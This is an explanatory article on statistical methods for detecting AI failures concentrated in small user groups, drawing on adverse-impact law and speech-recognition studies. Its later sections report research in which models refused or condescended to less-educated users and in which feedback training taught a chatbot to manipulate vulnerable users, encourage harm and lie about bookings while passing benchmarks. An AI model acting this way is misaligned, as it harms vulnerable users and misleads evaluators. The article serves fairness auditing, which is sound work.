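# Detecting differential failure rates of AI systems in small user groups

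## What differential failure means and why averages hide it

Differential failure occurs when an AI system fails more often for one group of people than for others. A speech recogniser may mistranscribe one accent far more often than the rest, or a chatbot may respond well to most people but badly to those who disclose a crisis. If the group is small, its failures barely change the system's average, and a test of ordinary size may include too few of its members to reveal the problem. Researchers can address this by measuring performance separately for each group, which they call disaggregated evaluation, but the groups most worth checking often have the least data.

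Groups shrink quickly when demographic attributes are combined. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses the records of 5,000 diabetes patients, of whom 2,689 were female, 620 were female and over 80, and 6 were female, over 80 and Hispanic. Crossing gender, age and ethnicity produced 32 groups, and a quarter of them had fewer than 10 patients. Analysts often leave such groups out or merge them into a category such as "other", and then nobody measures how the system treats those people.

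### Failures, groups and comparisons

A failure here is a specified wrong thing that the system does, and the failure rate is the share of a group's interactions in which the system does it. The failure must be specific enough for a grader to count, such as "offers no source of help after a user mentions suicide" rather than "gives poor advice". Measurements of misbehaviour are only as accurate as the graders behind them, according to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), a study that re-ran models on past conversations. If real failures occur in one conversation in a thousand, a grader that wrongly marks one sound conversation in a thousand as a failure will double the apparent rate.

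A subgroup is a set of users or contexts that share a feature, such as a dialect, a disability, or a disclosed crisis. A subgroup is small if the available data contains few examples of it, however common it is in the world. The diabetes records, for example, included only six Hispanic women over 80.

The comparison needs stating as well. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), the researchers compared each subgroup with everyone outside it. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use a more general definition, in which the disparity for a group G is

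disparity(G) = (average of L within G) − target.

For failure rates, L is 1 when the system fails and 0 when it does not, so its average within the group is the group's failure rate. The target can be the rate for all users or a chosen fixed limit. Comparing a tiny group with all users gives nearly the same gap as comparing it with everyone else, but for a large group the two gaps can differ a lot. If half of all users meet a failure 1% of the time and the other half 0.1% of the time, the first half's rate is 0.9 percentage points above the other half's but only 0.45 points above the overall average, because that average includes the first half.

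Once an auditor has defined the failure, the group and the comparison, they can ask whether there is a gap (detection), how large it is (estimation), and how bad it could be given the uncertainty in the data (bounding). The same data can answer one of these questions and leave another open. Kaye and Stern (2025), in *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods*, a guide for American judges, give the example of a company that hires 52% of men and 49% of women. With enough applicants, the gap would be clearly detectable, but it would still be only three percentage points. An estimated gap can also be large but too uncertain to show that a real difference exists. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) compared how well two kinds of clinical model performed across patient subgroups. The largest estimated gap was in a subgroup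 with so much statistical uncertainty that the estimate meant little by itself, and only 57 of 156 subgroups had enough data for an adequate test.

Cherian and Candès make a related distinction between flagging a group, which means declaring that it suffers a harmful disparity, and certifying it, which means declaring that the system performs adequately for it. An auditor who examines a group and does not flag it has not certified it. Cherian and Candès hold certificates to a stricter standard because they consider a false flag less harmful than a false assurance.

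### One group in two hundred

Suppose a group makes up 0.5% of a chatbot's conversations. It meets a certain failure in 1% of them, and everyone else meets it in 0.1%. The overall rate is the average of the two, weighted by each side's share of the conversations:

0.005 × 1% + 0.995 × 0.1% = 0.1045%.

The tenfold gap raises the average by less than a twentieth. The overall rate equals the majority's rate plus the group's share times the gap, or 0.1% + 0.005 × 0.9%, so a gap of any size raises the average by only one two-hundredth of that size. If the chatbot failed this group in every conversation, the overall rate would still be just under 0.6%.

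The average can even improve while a small group's failure rate rises. If a new version of the model cuts the majority's failure rate from 0.1% to 0.09% but doubles the group's rate to 2%, the overall rate falls to a little under 0.1%, and a developer who tracks that number will record an improvement.

Here is what a random sample of 10,000 conversations would hold.

| | The group | Everyone else | All users |
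|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1045% |
| Conversations in the sample | about 50 | about 9,950 | 10,000 |
| Failures to expect | 0.5 | 9.95 | 10.45 |

The sample would contain 10 failures on average without the gap and 10.45 with it. In most samples, the count would fall anywhere from 4 to 16 by chance, so we can't detect the gap from the total. Someone who watched only the overall rate would need roughly two million conversations to distinguish the excess from chance, and would have to know beforehand that the failure rate for everyone else was 0.1%.

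Looking at the group separately helps, but its 50 conversations can easily contain no failures. Each conversation goes well with probability 0.99, so the probability that all 50 go well is 0.99^50, or about 60%. A reviewer who reads all 10,000 conversations and grades them perfectly therefore has about a 60% chance of finding no failure in the group. The sample also can't show the true failure rate of 1%, because a single failure in 50 conversations gives a rate of 2%.

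The numbers are invented, but the pattern is familiar to people who evaluate machine learning systems. *meval* (2025), which presents a statistical toolbox for this kind of analysis, notes that aggregate test results often hide shortcomings in subgroups. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) recommends that researchers define their subgroups before they validate a system and report the worst group's performance beside the average. This is sound advice for groups of decent size, but among many small groups, one may have the worst observed rate by chance, since a single failure in 50 conversations produces a rate of 2%.

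### Telling a gap from bad luck

Suppose the reviewer finds one failure among the group's 50 conversations. To judge whether this is evidence of a gap, statisticians start with the null hypothesis that there is no gap, meaning the group fails at 0.1% like everyone else. They then calculate the p-value, which is the probability of getting data at least this extreme if the null hypothesis were true. Here, that is the probability of at least one failure in 50 conversations, which is 1 − 0.999^50, or 4.9%.

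By convention, a p-value below 5% counts as statistically significant, so this single failure just qualifies, but only because the calculation treats the 0.1% as exactly known. Suppose the reviewer has to estimate that rate from the other conversations in the sample, and finds 10 failures there. If all 11 failures were distributed by chance, there would be a 5.4% chance that at least one fell in a group that makes up 0.5% of the sample. The result is then no longer significant, although the chatbot hasn't changed. The 5% and 1% levels are only conventions, which Kaye and Stern describe as common.

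Larger samples make it easier to distinguish a real disparity from chance. Kaye and Stern illustrate this with the trial of the paediatrician Benjamin Spock, whose jury came from a panel of 350 people that included only 102 women. A random draw from a population that was half female would have given about 175, and the probability of a discrepancy that large is practically zero. Even a panel with 155 women would have given a p-value of about 4%.

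A p-value is easy to misread as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Kaye and Stern cite a 2014 appeals court opinion that made this mistake, taking a p-value of 0.068 to mean a 6.8% chance that a correlation was due to chance. The two probabilities can differ widely. An auditor might check 100 groups of 50 conversations each, where five groups have the tenfold gap and 95 have none, and raise an alarm at any failure. On average, about two of the five groups with the gap will set off an alarm, as will nearly five of the 95 without it. About 70% of the alarms will be false, even though each has a p-value just under 5%.

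The auditor can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is reporting a gap that doesn't exist, and the rule "raise an alarm at any failure" produces one 4.9% of the time for a group without a gap. A miss is failing to detect a real gap, and the same rule misses the tenfold gap about 60% of the time. Power is the probability of detecting a real gap, here about 40%, and it depends on the size of the gap and the amount of data. When a test with low power finds nothing, Kaye and Stern advise calling the result inconclusive rather than negative. This is probably the most useful statistical advice for readers of AI fairness audits, because a finding of "no significant difference" for a small group may mean only that the audit had little chance of detecting one.

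Raising the power to 80% in the example takes about 300 conversations from the group. In a sample that size, even a failure rate of 0.1% would produce at least one failure about 26% of the time, so one failure is no longer enough to trigger the alarm. Requiring at least two failures keeps the false alarm rate under 4%. Random sampling would have to draw 60,000 conversations to collect those 300.

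Subtler gaps take far more patients to detect. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of clinical risk models, simulated tests for a gap of five percentage points in how often a model catches true cases. The tests detected the gap 15% of the time with 1,000 patients per group, 73% with 8,000 and 88% with 12,000. None of the audit's 78 subgroup cells reached 8,000 patients. The median cell held 308, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, held 30.

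A confidence interval shows how large a group's failure rate could plausibly be, and how uncertain the estimate is, which a verdict of "significant" or "not significant" does not. It is a range of plausible values, calculated by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. For one failure in 50 conversations, the estimated rate is 2% and the 95% interval runs from about 0.05% to 10.6%. At the low end, the group does better than everyone else, and at the high end it does about a hundred times worse. (The interval includes everyone else's rate of 0.1% even though the first p-value fell below 5%, because the interval allows for error in both directions and the test covered only one.) The 95% is the method's long-run success rate, not the probability that this particular interval contains the true value. The interval also doesn't account for biased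 data. If the group members in the sample are the ones who had an easy time with the system, the interval will be too low and won't reveal the bias.

The systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* found that readers make fewer mistakes when they see estimates with intervals rather than significance tests. They are less likely to conclude flatly that an effect does or does not exist, though many are still too certain that the interval contains the true value.

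To bound how high the failure rate could be, an auditor uses the upper limit of the interval rather than the estimate of 2%. The auditor can calculate this limit even when no failures have appeared. Zero failures in 50 conversations is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%.

### Why the methods come from hiring

Adverse impact analysis, the study of whether hiring and promotion procedures disadvantage a group, has faced most of these difficulties for half a century. It compares the pass rates of two groups, one of which often contains only a handful of people. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court recognised that employers can be liable for such effects whatever their intent, and federal agencies adopted common guidelines in 1978. Under those guidelines (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally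 counts as evidence of adverse impact, but even a larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant.

Because money and reputations depend on the results of an adverse impact analysis, opposing experts have attacked nearly every choice an analyst can make. The Center for Corporate Equality convened 70 experts for its *Technical Advisory Committee Report on Best Practices in Adverse Impact Analyses* because guidance was scarce and even professionals within one organisation disagreed about method. The handbook *Adverse Impact Analysis* describes lower courts that had struggled with the concept for almost 40 years and still differed on important points. These disputes are useful to someone auditing an AI system because they show where each method fails under hostile examination.

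In June 2026 the Justice Department declared the 1978 guidelines unconstitutional in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), and a proposal to rescind them has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. This legal dispute is about when an employer should be liable and doesn't change how to compare two rates.

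Two differences limit how much an AI auditor can borrow from employment testing. Employers reject people often, so even a small group supplies plenty of both outcomes. If a test passes 60% of other applicants and 40% of a group of 50, an analyst has more than an 80% chance of detecting the gap. With the same 50 observations, the chance of detecting the chatbot's tenfold gap was 40%. AI failures can also be much rarer than one in a hundred. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that a model may behave safely throughout a small trial and still produce dangerous output once it handles billions of requests. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a test of one million. Deployment also brings more varied inputs than testing does, as *PosteriorBench* (2026) notes.

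The other difference favours the AI auditor, because a developer can put the same query to a model a thousand times, while nobody can rerun last year's hiring round with the same applicants. Jones and colleagues base their forecasts on the elicitation probability, which is the probability that a fresh response to a given query shows a specified behaviour. Repeated sampling can measure that probability closely for the 50 conversations in the example, but it provides no data on the conversations that other members of the group would have had.

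## How AI failures come to fall on a few users

An AI system can fail a small group more often than everyone else for different reasons. Its training data may hold few examples of how the group speaks, it may change its answers according to who the user seems to be, or training on users' approval may teach it to treat some people harmfully because those people reward it. An auditor needs to know the cause because it is fairly easy to test a group that shares a medical diagnosis, but not one defined only by how the system learned to treat it.

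### Too few examples to learn from

People with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, make up roughly 0.06% of the population and tend to speak with long pauses. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues tested how well OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper transcribed their speech in *Careless Whisper* (2024). They used interviews from AphasiaBank, a research archive in which people with and without aphasia answer the same questions and retell the same stories. The researchers split the interviews into segments of about a sentence each, with 5,335 from speakers with aphasia and 7,805 from a control group.

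The researchers counted invented text, meaning whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. They ran every segment through Whisper twice, in April and May 2023, and looked for transcripts that differed by several words and were longer than what the speaker had said. This works because Whisper's invented text tends to change from run to run. One speaker had said only a few words about bread and peanut butter. The first transcript added "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter", and the second added a line about egg wash. The researchers checked these transcripts by hand and confirmed invented text in 187 segments. The method would have missed any invented text that was the same in both runs, so the true rates are probably higher.

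Whisper invented text in 1.7% of the segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of the control segments (p = 0.019). The gap remained when the researchers compared speakers of similar age, gender, race and education (1.8% against 1.1%). About 38% of the invented passages contained something harmful, such as violence or a made-up relationship or illness. The p-value matches a calculation that treats all 13,140 segments as independent, but they came from only 437 people, about 30 segments each. If a few speakers account for many of the inventions, that calculation overstates the evidence for a gap.

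Pauses seem to explain much of the difference. Recordings of speakers with aphasia contained no detectable speech for 41% of their length, against 15% for the control group. In a regression that included both silence and aphasia, longer silences clearly predicted invented text, while aphasia itself had a weaker association that was not significant at the 5% level. Koenecke and colleagues suspect that Whisper, which generates text much as a language model does, fills the silence with plausible words. They found no invented text when they ran the same 187 segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI. But they had chosen those segments because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison doesn't measure how often the other services fail on other recordings.

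None of this proves that scarce training data is to blame, but Moure, Pokel and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*. They studied dysarthria, a motor speech disorder that conditions such as Parkinson's disease and cerebral palsy can cause. They measured word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number spoken. The open model Voxtral-Small had an error rate of 13.9% on 11,218 recordings. Further training on dysarthric speech cut this to 6.7%, even for speakers whose recordings the model had never processed. Describing the speaker's condition in the prompt without further training brought negligible improvements and often made transcripts worse. The training and test recordings came from the same collection, so some of the gain from training may come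 from learning its recording conditions and typical phrases. Still, the error rate would be unlikely to halve if the model had already learned from plenty of such speech.

### Whether newer speech models still do this

Whisper improved quickly. When Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 segments in December 2023, it still invented text for only 12. Nine of those came from speakers with aphasia, so the remaining failures may have become more concentrated in that group, but 12 cases are too few to tell.

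*Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, compared six commercial services on longer recordings from the same archive. It confirmed 56 inventions, all by Whisper, including 53 in transcripts of speakers with aphasia. Those speakers supplied 70% of the recordings, so an even spread would have given them about 39. The study appeared in June 2026, but its transcripts date from October 2023, so it describes an older generation of systems.

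All six services also had higher word error rates for speakers with aphasia, by an average of 6 to 10 percentage points, but the gap was much larger for the most severe cases. The error rate was about 7% for the control group, 12% for people with anomic aphasia, a mild form, and 31% for people with global aphasia, the most severe form. Whisper ranked third of the six services for anomic aphasia and last for global aphasia. Only 12 speakers had global aphasia, so a buyer would have little evidence for choosing a service for such patients.

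Tests of more recent systems mostly measure word errors rather than invented text, and still find large gaps. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested eight services, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The leading systems had error rates of 1% to 2% for mild dysarthria, but every system exceeded 51% for severe dysarthria. The test had only eight speakers, four of them with severe dysarthria. In *The PARLO Dementia Corpus* (2026), a collection of German recordings, three recognisers had higher error rates for people with mild cognitive impairment than for healthy speakers, and higher still for people with dementia. For aphasia, *Task-Dependent Linguistic Measures in Aphasia Discourse* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark by Kollapally and Akers in which the best of four recognisers had a median error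 rate of about 21%.

Whisper has continued to turn silence into words since the 2023 tests. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, found that its large-v3 version wrote text for 87% of recordings that contained no speech. Adjusting the model's internal activations reduced this to 27%. The rate before adjustment depends heavily on the recordings, since an earlier test by Barański and colleagues found 40% (cited in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, 2026). Changing the model can also help speakers with aphasia. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) describes a version of Whisper for word-for-word transcription that invented no harmful text on the recordings Koenecke and colleagues had identified, though it got stuck repeating itself on 10 of them.

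### Answers that depend on who the user seems to be

A model that can answer a question correctly may still give some users worse answers. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) asked GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a short biography of the user. The biographies varied in education, fluency in English and country of origin. They used 1,000 science exam questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions, and asked each one without a biography as a baseline. Because the questions stayed the same, any difference had to come from the biography, not from some users asking harder questions.

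All three models were significantly less accurate on the questions about misconceptions for less educated users and for non-native speakers than at baseline, and accuracy dropped most for users who were both. The models did better overall on the science questions, and the gaps were smaller. GPT-4's drop for less educated users on those questions was not statistically significant. Nationality made little difference among highly educated users, except that Claude did worse for those from Iran. Nationality had a larger effect when the biography also described little schooling.

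Refusal rates varied more between models. Claude refused almost 11% of questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.61% at baseline, while GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused these users no more often than other users. Claude sometimes withheld answers it gave correctly to other users, on subjects including anatomy, nuclear power and women's health. The researchers read the refusals and judged about 44% of Claude's responses to less educated users condescending or mocking, compared with less than 1% of its responses to highly educated users.

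Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest two causes but did not test them. The models may have learned prejudice from their training data, or human raters with little knowledge of a subject may have rewarded answers that confirmed what they already believed.

The experiment clearly shows that a description of the user can change the answer, but it is a poor guide to how often this happens in practice. People rarely introduce themselves before asking a science question, and the researchers acknowledge that the user biographies, many of which a language model wrote, may exaggerate stereotypes. The setup is somewhat more realistic for chatbots that remember personal details across conversations. All three models are also long out of date, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current models.

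A more recent result is consistent with this but harder to interpret. When Moure and colleagues added a description of the speaker's condition to the prompt, the share of recordings that Google's Gemma-4-12B refused to transcribe rose from 2.4% to about 24%. The mention of disability may have caused the refusals, but extra text of any sort might have done the same. On two other models, irrelevant text of the same length harmed transcription almost as much as a clinical description did.

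### Training that rewards pleasing the user

Developers can train a chatbot on its users' reactions, such as a thumbs up or down. Most users may reward good advice, but some will reward responses that harm them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what a model learns from this mixed feedback.

The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, and used other language models in place of people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the users' backgrounds and opening situations. In most settings, a copy of Llama 3 played the user and rated the chatbot's response. The reward was this simulated satisfaction, converted into a thumbs up or a thumbs down, so harm was never rewarded directly. Each round of training made responses like the approved ones more likely and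 responses like the rejected ones less likely, and the updated model then talked to more users.

In the first experiments, every user could be manipulated. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage drug use, to agree with extreme political views, and to tell customers that a failed booking had gone through.

The researchers then made the population more realistic in a setting that resembled therapy, where users described temptations such as drugs or violence. Only 2% of users would approve of a response that encouraged them to give in. Their backgrounds implied that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, while the other 98% came across as independent and rewarded sound advice. After training, the model encouraged the harmful behaviour among the 2% and continued to advise everyone else properly. The result held when the researchers left out the description of the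 users as gullible.

Standard evaluations did not detect the change. The researchers ran public benchmarks for toxicity and for sycophancy, which is telling people what they want to hear. Scores often barely moved even when all the users in a model's training were manipulable, and when only 2% were, scores did not differ from the original model's. This problem is harder to detect than the chatbot failure in the previous section, where a sample of 10,000 conversations included about 50 from the affected group. A benchmark may contain nobody who resembles the targeted users, and adding more questions of the same sort won't change that.

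The obvious remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data, up to three quarters of the training material, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting but improved the benchmark scores, so the model appeared safer than it was. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking customers out of booking instead.

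These experiments do not show that any deployed product targets vulnerable users. No real person took part, and the researchers decided what the susceptible users would reward. Real users of this kind may be rarer, less consistent or harder to recognise from what they write. The largest model tested had 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Williams and colleagues reply that their argument requires only a small minority of real users to reward harmful answers. That assumption seems modest, but even if it holds, the effect may not persist through the rest of a company's training.

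Research with real people has not yet tested whether ordinary training teaches a model to single out certain users. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The model could manipulate when prompted to, and it changed some participants' beliefs and behaviour, with results that differed by country and topic. But the researchers gave the model a covert goal, so the study doesn't test what ordinary training had taught it.

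### Which groups a tester could name in advance

Scarce training data usually harms groups that a tester can name, such as people with aphasia or speakers of a dialect or minority language. Aphasia, for example, has a diagnosis, patient organisations and an archive of recordings. But the named group may not match the people the system fails. If pauses cause a transcription system to invent text, comparing users by diagnosis misses people who pause for other reasons, such as some very old people and language learners. It also averages together people with mild and severe aphasia. In this case, the tester can measure the pauses directly from the audio.

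When a model responds differently depending on who the user seems to be, testers can name only some of the groups affected. They can write messages that differ only in obvious traits such as the user's apparent education, fluency or nationality. But the number of combinations of these traits grows quickly, and the model may also react to a turn of phrase that no tester thought to vary.

Training on user feedback can make failures fall on a group that nobody could have named in advance, because it favours whatever cue predicts approval, and that cue need not correspond to a demographic category. Williams and colleagues could check how the model treated the 2% because they had created those users. A developer using feedback from real users would not know which ones to check, and would have to search the training conversations for clusters of harmful responses.

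### Failures that users never report

Two studies of real conversations from 2026 suggest that most people affected by an AI failure would not identify themselves by complaining, so complaints may be a poor way to find a group that nobody has named.

*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) analysed 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled 63% of them as containing some kind of failure. In 79% of the failures the user gave no sign that anything was wrong, in 12% the problem was visible, and the rest were mixed. Often the user left or accepted a confident wrong answer.

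The 79% figure is high partly because most of the conversations contained only one user message, so the user had no chance to object. Among longer conversations, the invisible share was 50%. The labels also depend on AI judgment. A second model agreed with 94% of them, but both models could still judge an answer differently from the person who asked the question.

Potts and Sudhof had four newer models answer 2,000 of the original single messages to see whether they would do better. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were again invisible. Of these two results, only the lower failure rate is informative, because the original users never saw the new answers and could not have reacted to any failures in them.

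Asking users about their conversations reveals some failures that transcripts don't show. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) had college students submit their ChatGPT conversations over two weeks with a rating and a note on how each had gone. The average rating was 4.19 out of 5, yet 45 of the 194 conversations (23%) did not achieve what the student wanted. One student rated a long conversation 4 out of 5 while noting that about 10% of the information was inaccurate. The students chose which conversations to submit, so 23% is not an estimate of ChatGPT's overall failure rate. The method also misses errors that the students didn't notice.

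Silent failures make gaps between groups harder to detect if some groups stay silent more often than others, and there are reasons to think they do. Potts and Sudhof found visible failures most strongly associated with software development, where users can often tell that something is broken. Someone who asks about an unfamiliar subject is less likely to notice a failure. People with aphasia often have difficulty writing and typing, which makes it harder for them to complain. When Mei and colleagues surveyed seven people with aphasia, six said that speech recognition worked moderately or very well for them, despite the higher error rates in the same study. The sample is too small to represent everyone with aphasia, but the answers show that satisfaction and accuracy can diverge.

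Unequal reporting can hide even a large gap in failure rates. Suppose a chatbot fails a small group in 1% of conversations and everyone else in 0.1%, but members of the group report one failure in 50 while other users report one in five. Each group then sends two complaints per 10,000 conversations, and the tenfold gap disappears from the complaint data. Feedback from the users in Williams and colleagues' experiment would be even more misleading, because the 2% whom the model harmed gave it a thumbs up.

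## When a gap counts as adverse impact

The same gap between two failure rates can look trivial or alarming depending on how an auditor expresses it. In 1978, US employment regulators chose the ratio of the groups' pass rates. That ratio works acceptably when employers reject many applicants, but most of the failures an AI auditor looks for are rare, and when failures are rare the ratio stays close to 1 even if one group fails several times as often as the other.

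### Difference, ratio and odds ratio

Let *a* be the failure rate in the group and *b* the failure rate in the comparison group. The simplest measure is the difference, *a* − *b*. Multiplying it by the group's number of interactions gives the number of extra failures the group experiences. The ratio of failure rates, *a* / *b*, shows how many times as often the group experiences failures as the comparison group does. An auditor can also use the ratio of success rates, (1 − *a*) / (1 − *b*), as employment regulators do with the shares of applicants hired or promoted.

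The odds ratio avoids having to choose between failures and successes. The odds of failure are the number of failures divided by the number of successes, and the odds ratio compares the two groups' odds:

odds ratio = [*a* / (1 − *a*)] ÷ [*b* / (1 − *b*)].

Counting successes instead of failures simply inverts the odds ratio, so 4 becomes 1/4. The ratio's drawback is that readers tend to mistake it for a ratio of failure rates, which it approximates well only when failures are rare.

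The table applies the four measures to three cases. Two are from the EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification (Questions and Answers)*, which explains the 1978 guidelines to employers. In one, an employer hires 48 of 80 white applicants and 12 of 40 Black applicants. In the other, a check of arrest records disqualifies 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic white people. The third is the invented chatbot from earlier, which fails a small group in 1% of conversations and everyone else in 0.1%.

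| | Hiring | Arrest records | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rates compared | 70% and 40% | 10% and 4% | 1% and 0.1% |
| Difference | 30 points | 6 points | 0.9 points |
| Ratio of success rates | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Ratio of failure rates | 1.75 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Odds ratio of failure | 3.5 | 2.7 | 10.1 |

The chatbot has the smallest gap when measured by the difference or the ratio of success rates, but the largest when measured by the ratio of failure rates. All three numbers are correct, so if an auditor reports only one, the choice of which partly determines how serious the gap seems.

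### The four-fifths rule

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US law against job discrimination, adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures with other federal agencies. The EEOC (1978) generally treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a sign of adverse impact, but not a rate above that threshold. The threshold applies to the ratio of success rates.

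Under the Guidelines, a smaller gap may still count if it is "significant in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer discouraged a group from applying. A larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting has made a group's applicants unusual. When the evidence points to adverse impact but the numbers are "too small to be reliable", the agencies may look at results "over a longer period of time". They may also look at other employers' results from using the same procedure in the same way.

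To apply the rule, an employer divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. The EEOC gives an example with hiring rates of 60% for white applicants, 51% for Black applicants, 48% for Hispanic applicants and 45% for American Indian applicants. The ratios to the white rate are 85%, 80% and 75%, so the rule indicates adverse impact only for American Indian applicants.

Each group is compared with the group that did best, rather than with everyone else or with the average. An AI auditor who applies the same procedure to failure rates may have to divide by zero, because the rate in the denominator will often come from a small group with no recorded failures.

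The agencies chose a rule of thumb over a significance test because of the test's low power. The EEOC explains that in a small sample, even a large real difference is unlikely to reach significance at the 5% level. But the rule of thumb raises many false alarms. If 20 Black and 80 white applicants each have a 20% chance of being hired, the Black hiring rate will still fall below four-fifths of the white rate about a third of the time.

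### When one different decision would reverse the result

Question 21 in the EEOC guide deals with these false alarms. An employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants (20%) and 3 of 20 Black applicants (15%). The ratio is 75%, which violates the four-fifths rule. If the employer had hired one more Black applicant in place of a white one, the Black rate would have been 20% and the white rate 18.75%. The agencies generally consider it inappropriate to act when one different choice would have given the disadvantaged group the higher rate. But if the lower rate persists over time, they treat the pattern as adverse impact.

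This check is easy to apply to AI failures. In the earlier example, a reviewer found one failure in 50 conversations from the small group. If that conversation had gone well, the group's failure rate would have been zero, lower than everyone else's, so the reviewer should not report a gap on that evidence alone. If there had been two failures, changing one to a success would leave a rate of 2%, still about 20 times everyone else's.

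The check removes many false alarms but not all of them. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1% for everyone and a group has 500 conversations. The group will have at least one failure about 39% of the time, which makes its observed rate at least double the general one. The check requires the result to survive one changed outcome, so the group needs at least two failures, and that happens by chance about 9% of the time.

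### Jones v. City of Boston

The weakness of a pass-rate ratio became obvious in a lawsuit over a drug test that very few people failed. In 1999 Boston's police department began testing officers' hair every year for cocaine and other drugs. After a positive result for cocaine, a doctor checked for a medical explanation, and the officer could ask for a test of a second hair sample. Officers who still tested positive were fired unless they agreed to drug rehabilitation and an unpaid suspension of 45 working days.

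Ten Black plaintiffs sued. Seven were officers the department had fired, one was a former cadet, one had accepted rehabilitation and kept working, and one had lost a job offer. They denied using cocaine and argued that the test gave false positives for hair types common among Black people. Their experts said that melanin binds cocaine residue, and that powder from other people's drug use can settle in hair and become part of it, especially after certain cosmetic treatments. The city's experts answered that studies had validated hair testing, and that the ratio of Black to white people's positive rates was about the same in urine and blood tests as in hair tests.

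The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, set out the counts by year in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014). Neither side disputed those counts, and the percentages here are calculated from them.

| Year | Black officers: positive / tested | White officers: positive / tested | Positive rates | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 15 / 521 | 10 / 1,491 | 2.88% and 0.67% | 3.43 |
| 2000 | 4 / 537 | 3 / 1,467 | 0.74% and 0.20% | 1.35 |
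| 2001 | 3 / 530 | 3 / 1,404 | 0.57% and 0.21% | 0.81 |
| 2002 | 15 / 532 | 4 / 1,375 | 2.82% and 0.29% | 4.41 |
| 2003 | 6 / 529 | 3 / 1,260 | 1.13% and 0.24% | 2.01 |
| 2004 | 4 / 522 | 4 / 1,260 | 0.77% and 0.32% | 1.92 |
| 2005 | 3 / 529 | 1 / 1,289 | 0.57% and 0.08% | 1.43 |
| 2006 | 5 / 522 | 2 / 1,289 | 0.96% and 0.16% | 1.95 |
| All years | 55 / 4,222 | 30 / 10,835 | 1.30% and 0.28% | 7.14 |

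The last column comes from the city's own calculations and measures how far the results depart from what equal rates would produce. A value of 1.96 corresponds to a p-value of 5%, so three of the eight years were significant on their own. (The figure for 2004 looks like an error, since the usual formula gives about 1.3 for those counts.)

Over the eight years, Black officers tested positive 4.7 times as often as white officers (odds ratio 4.8). If they had tested positive at the white officers' rate, they would have had about 12 positive results instead of 55. But 98.7% of their tests were negative, compared with 99.7% for white officers, a difference of about one percentage point. The ratio of these pass rates is 0.99, well above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, and the results also satisfied the rule in every individual year.

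In 2012 the trial court ruled for the city. It held that the gap had to be practically as well as statistically significant, and it used the four-fifths rule to judge whether the gap was large enough to matter. The First Circuit reversed this in 2014, holding that plaintiffs with competent evidence of statistical significance don't also have to prove practical significance to establish disparate impact. The city also objected that the tests were not independent because many of the same officers appeared in several years' data, but the court found that the city had not developed this argument in time.

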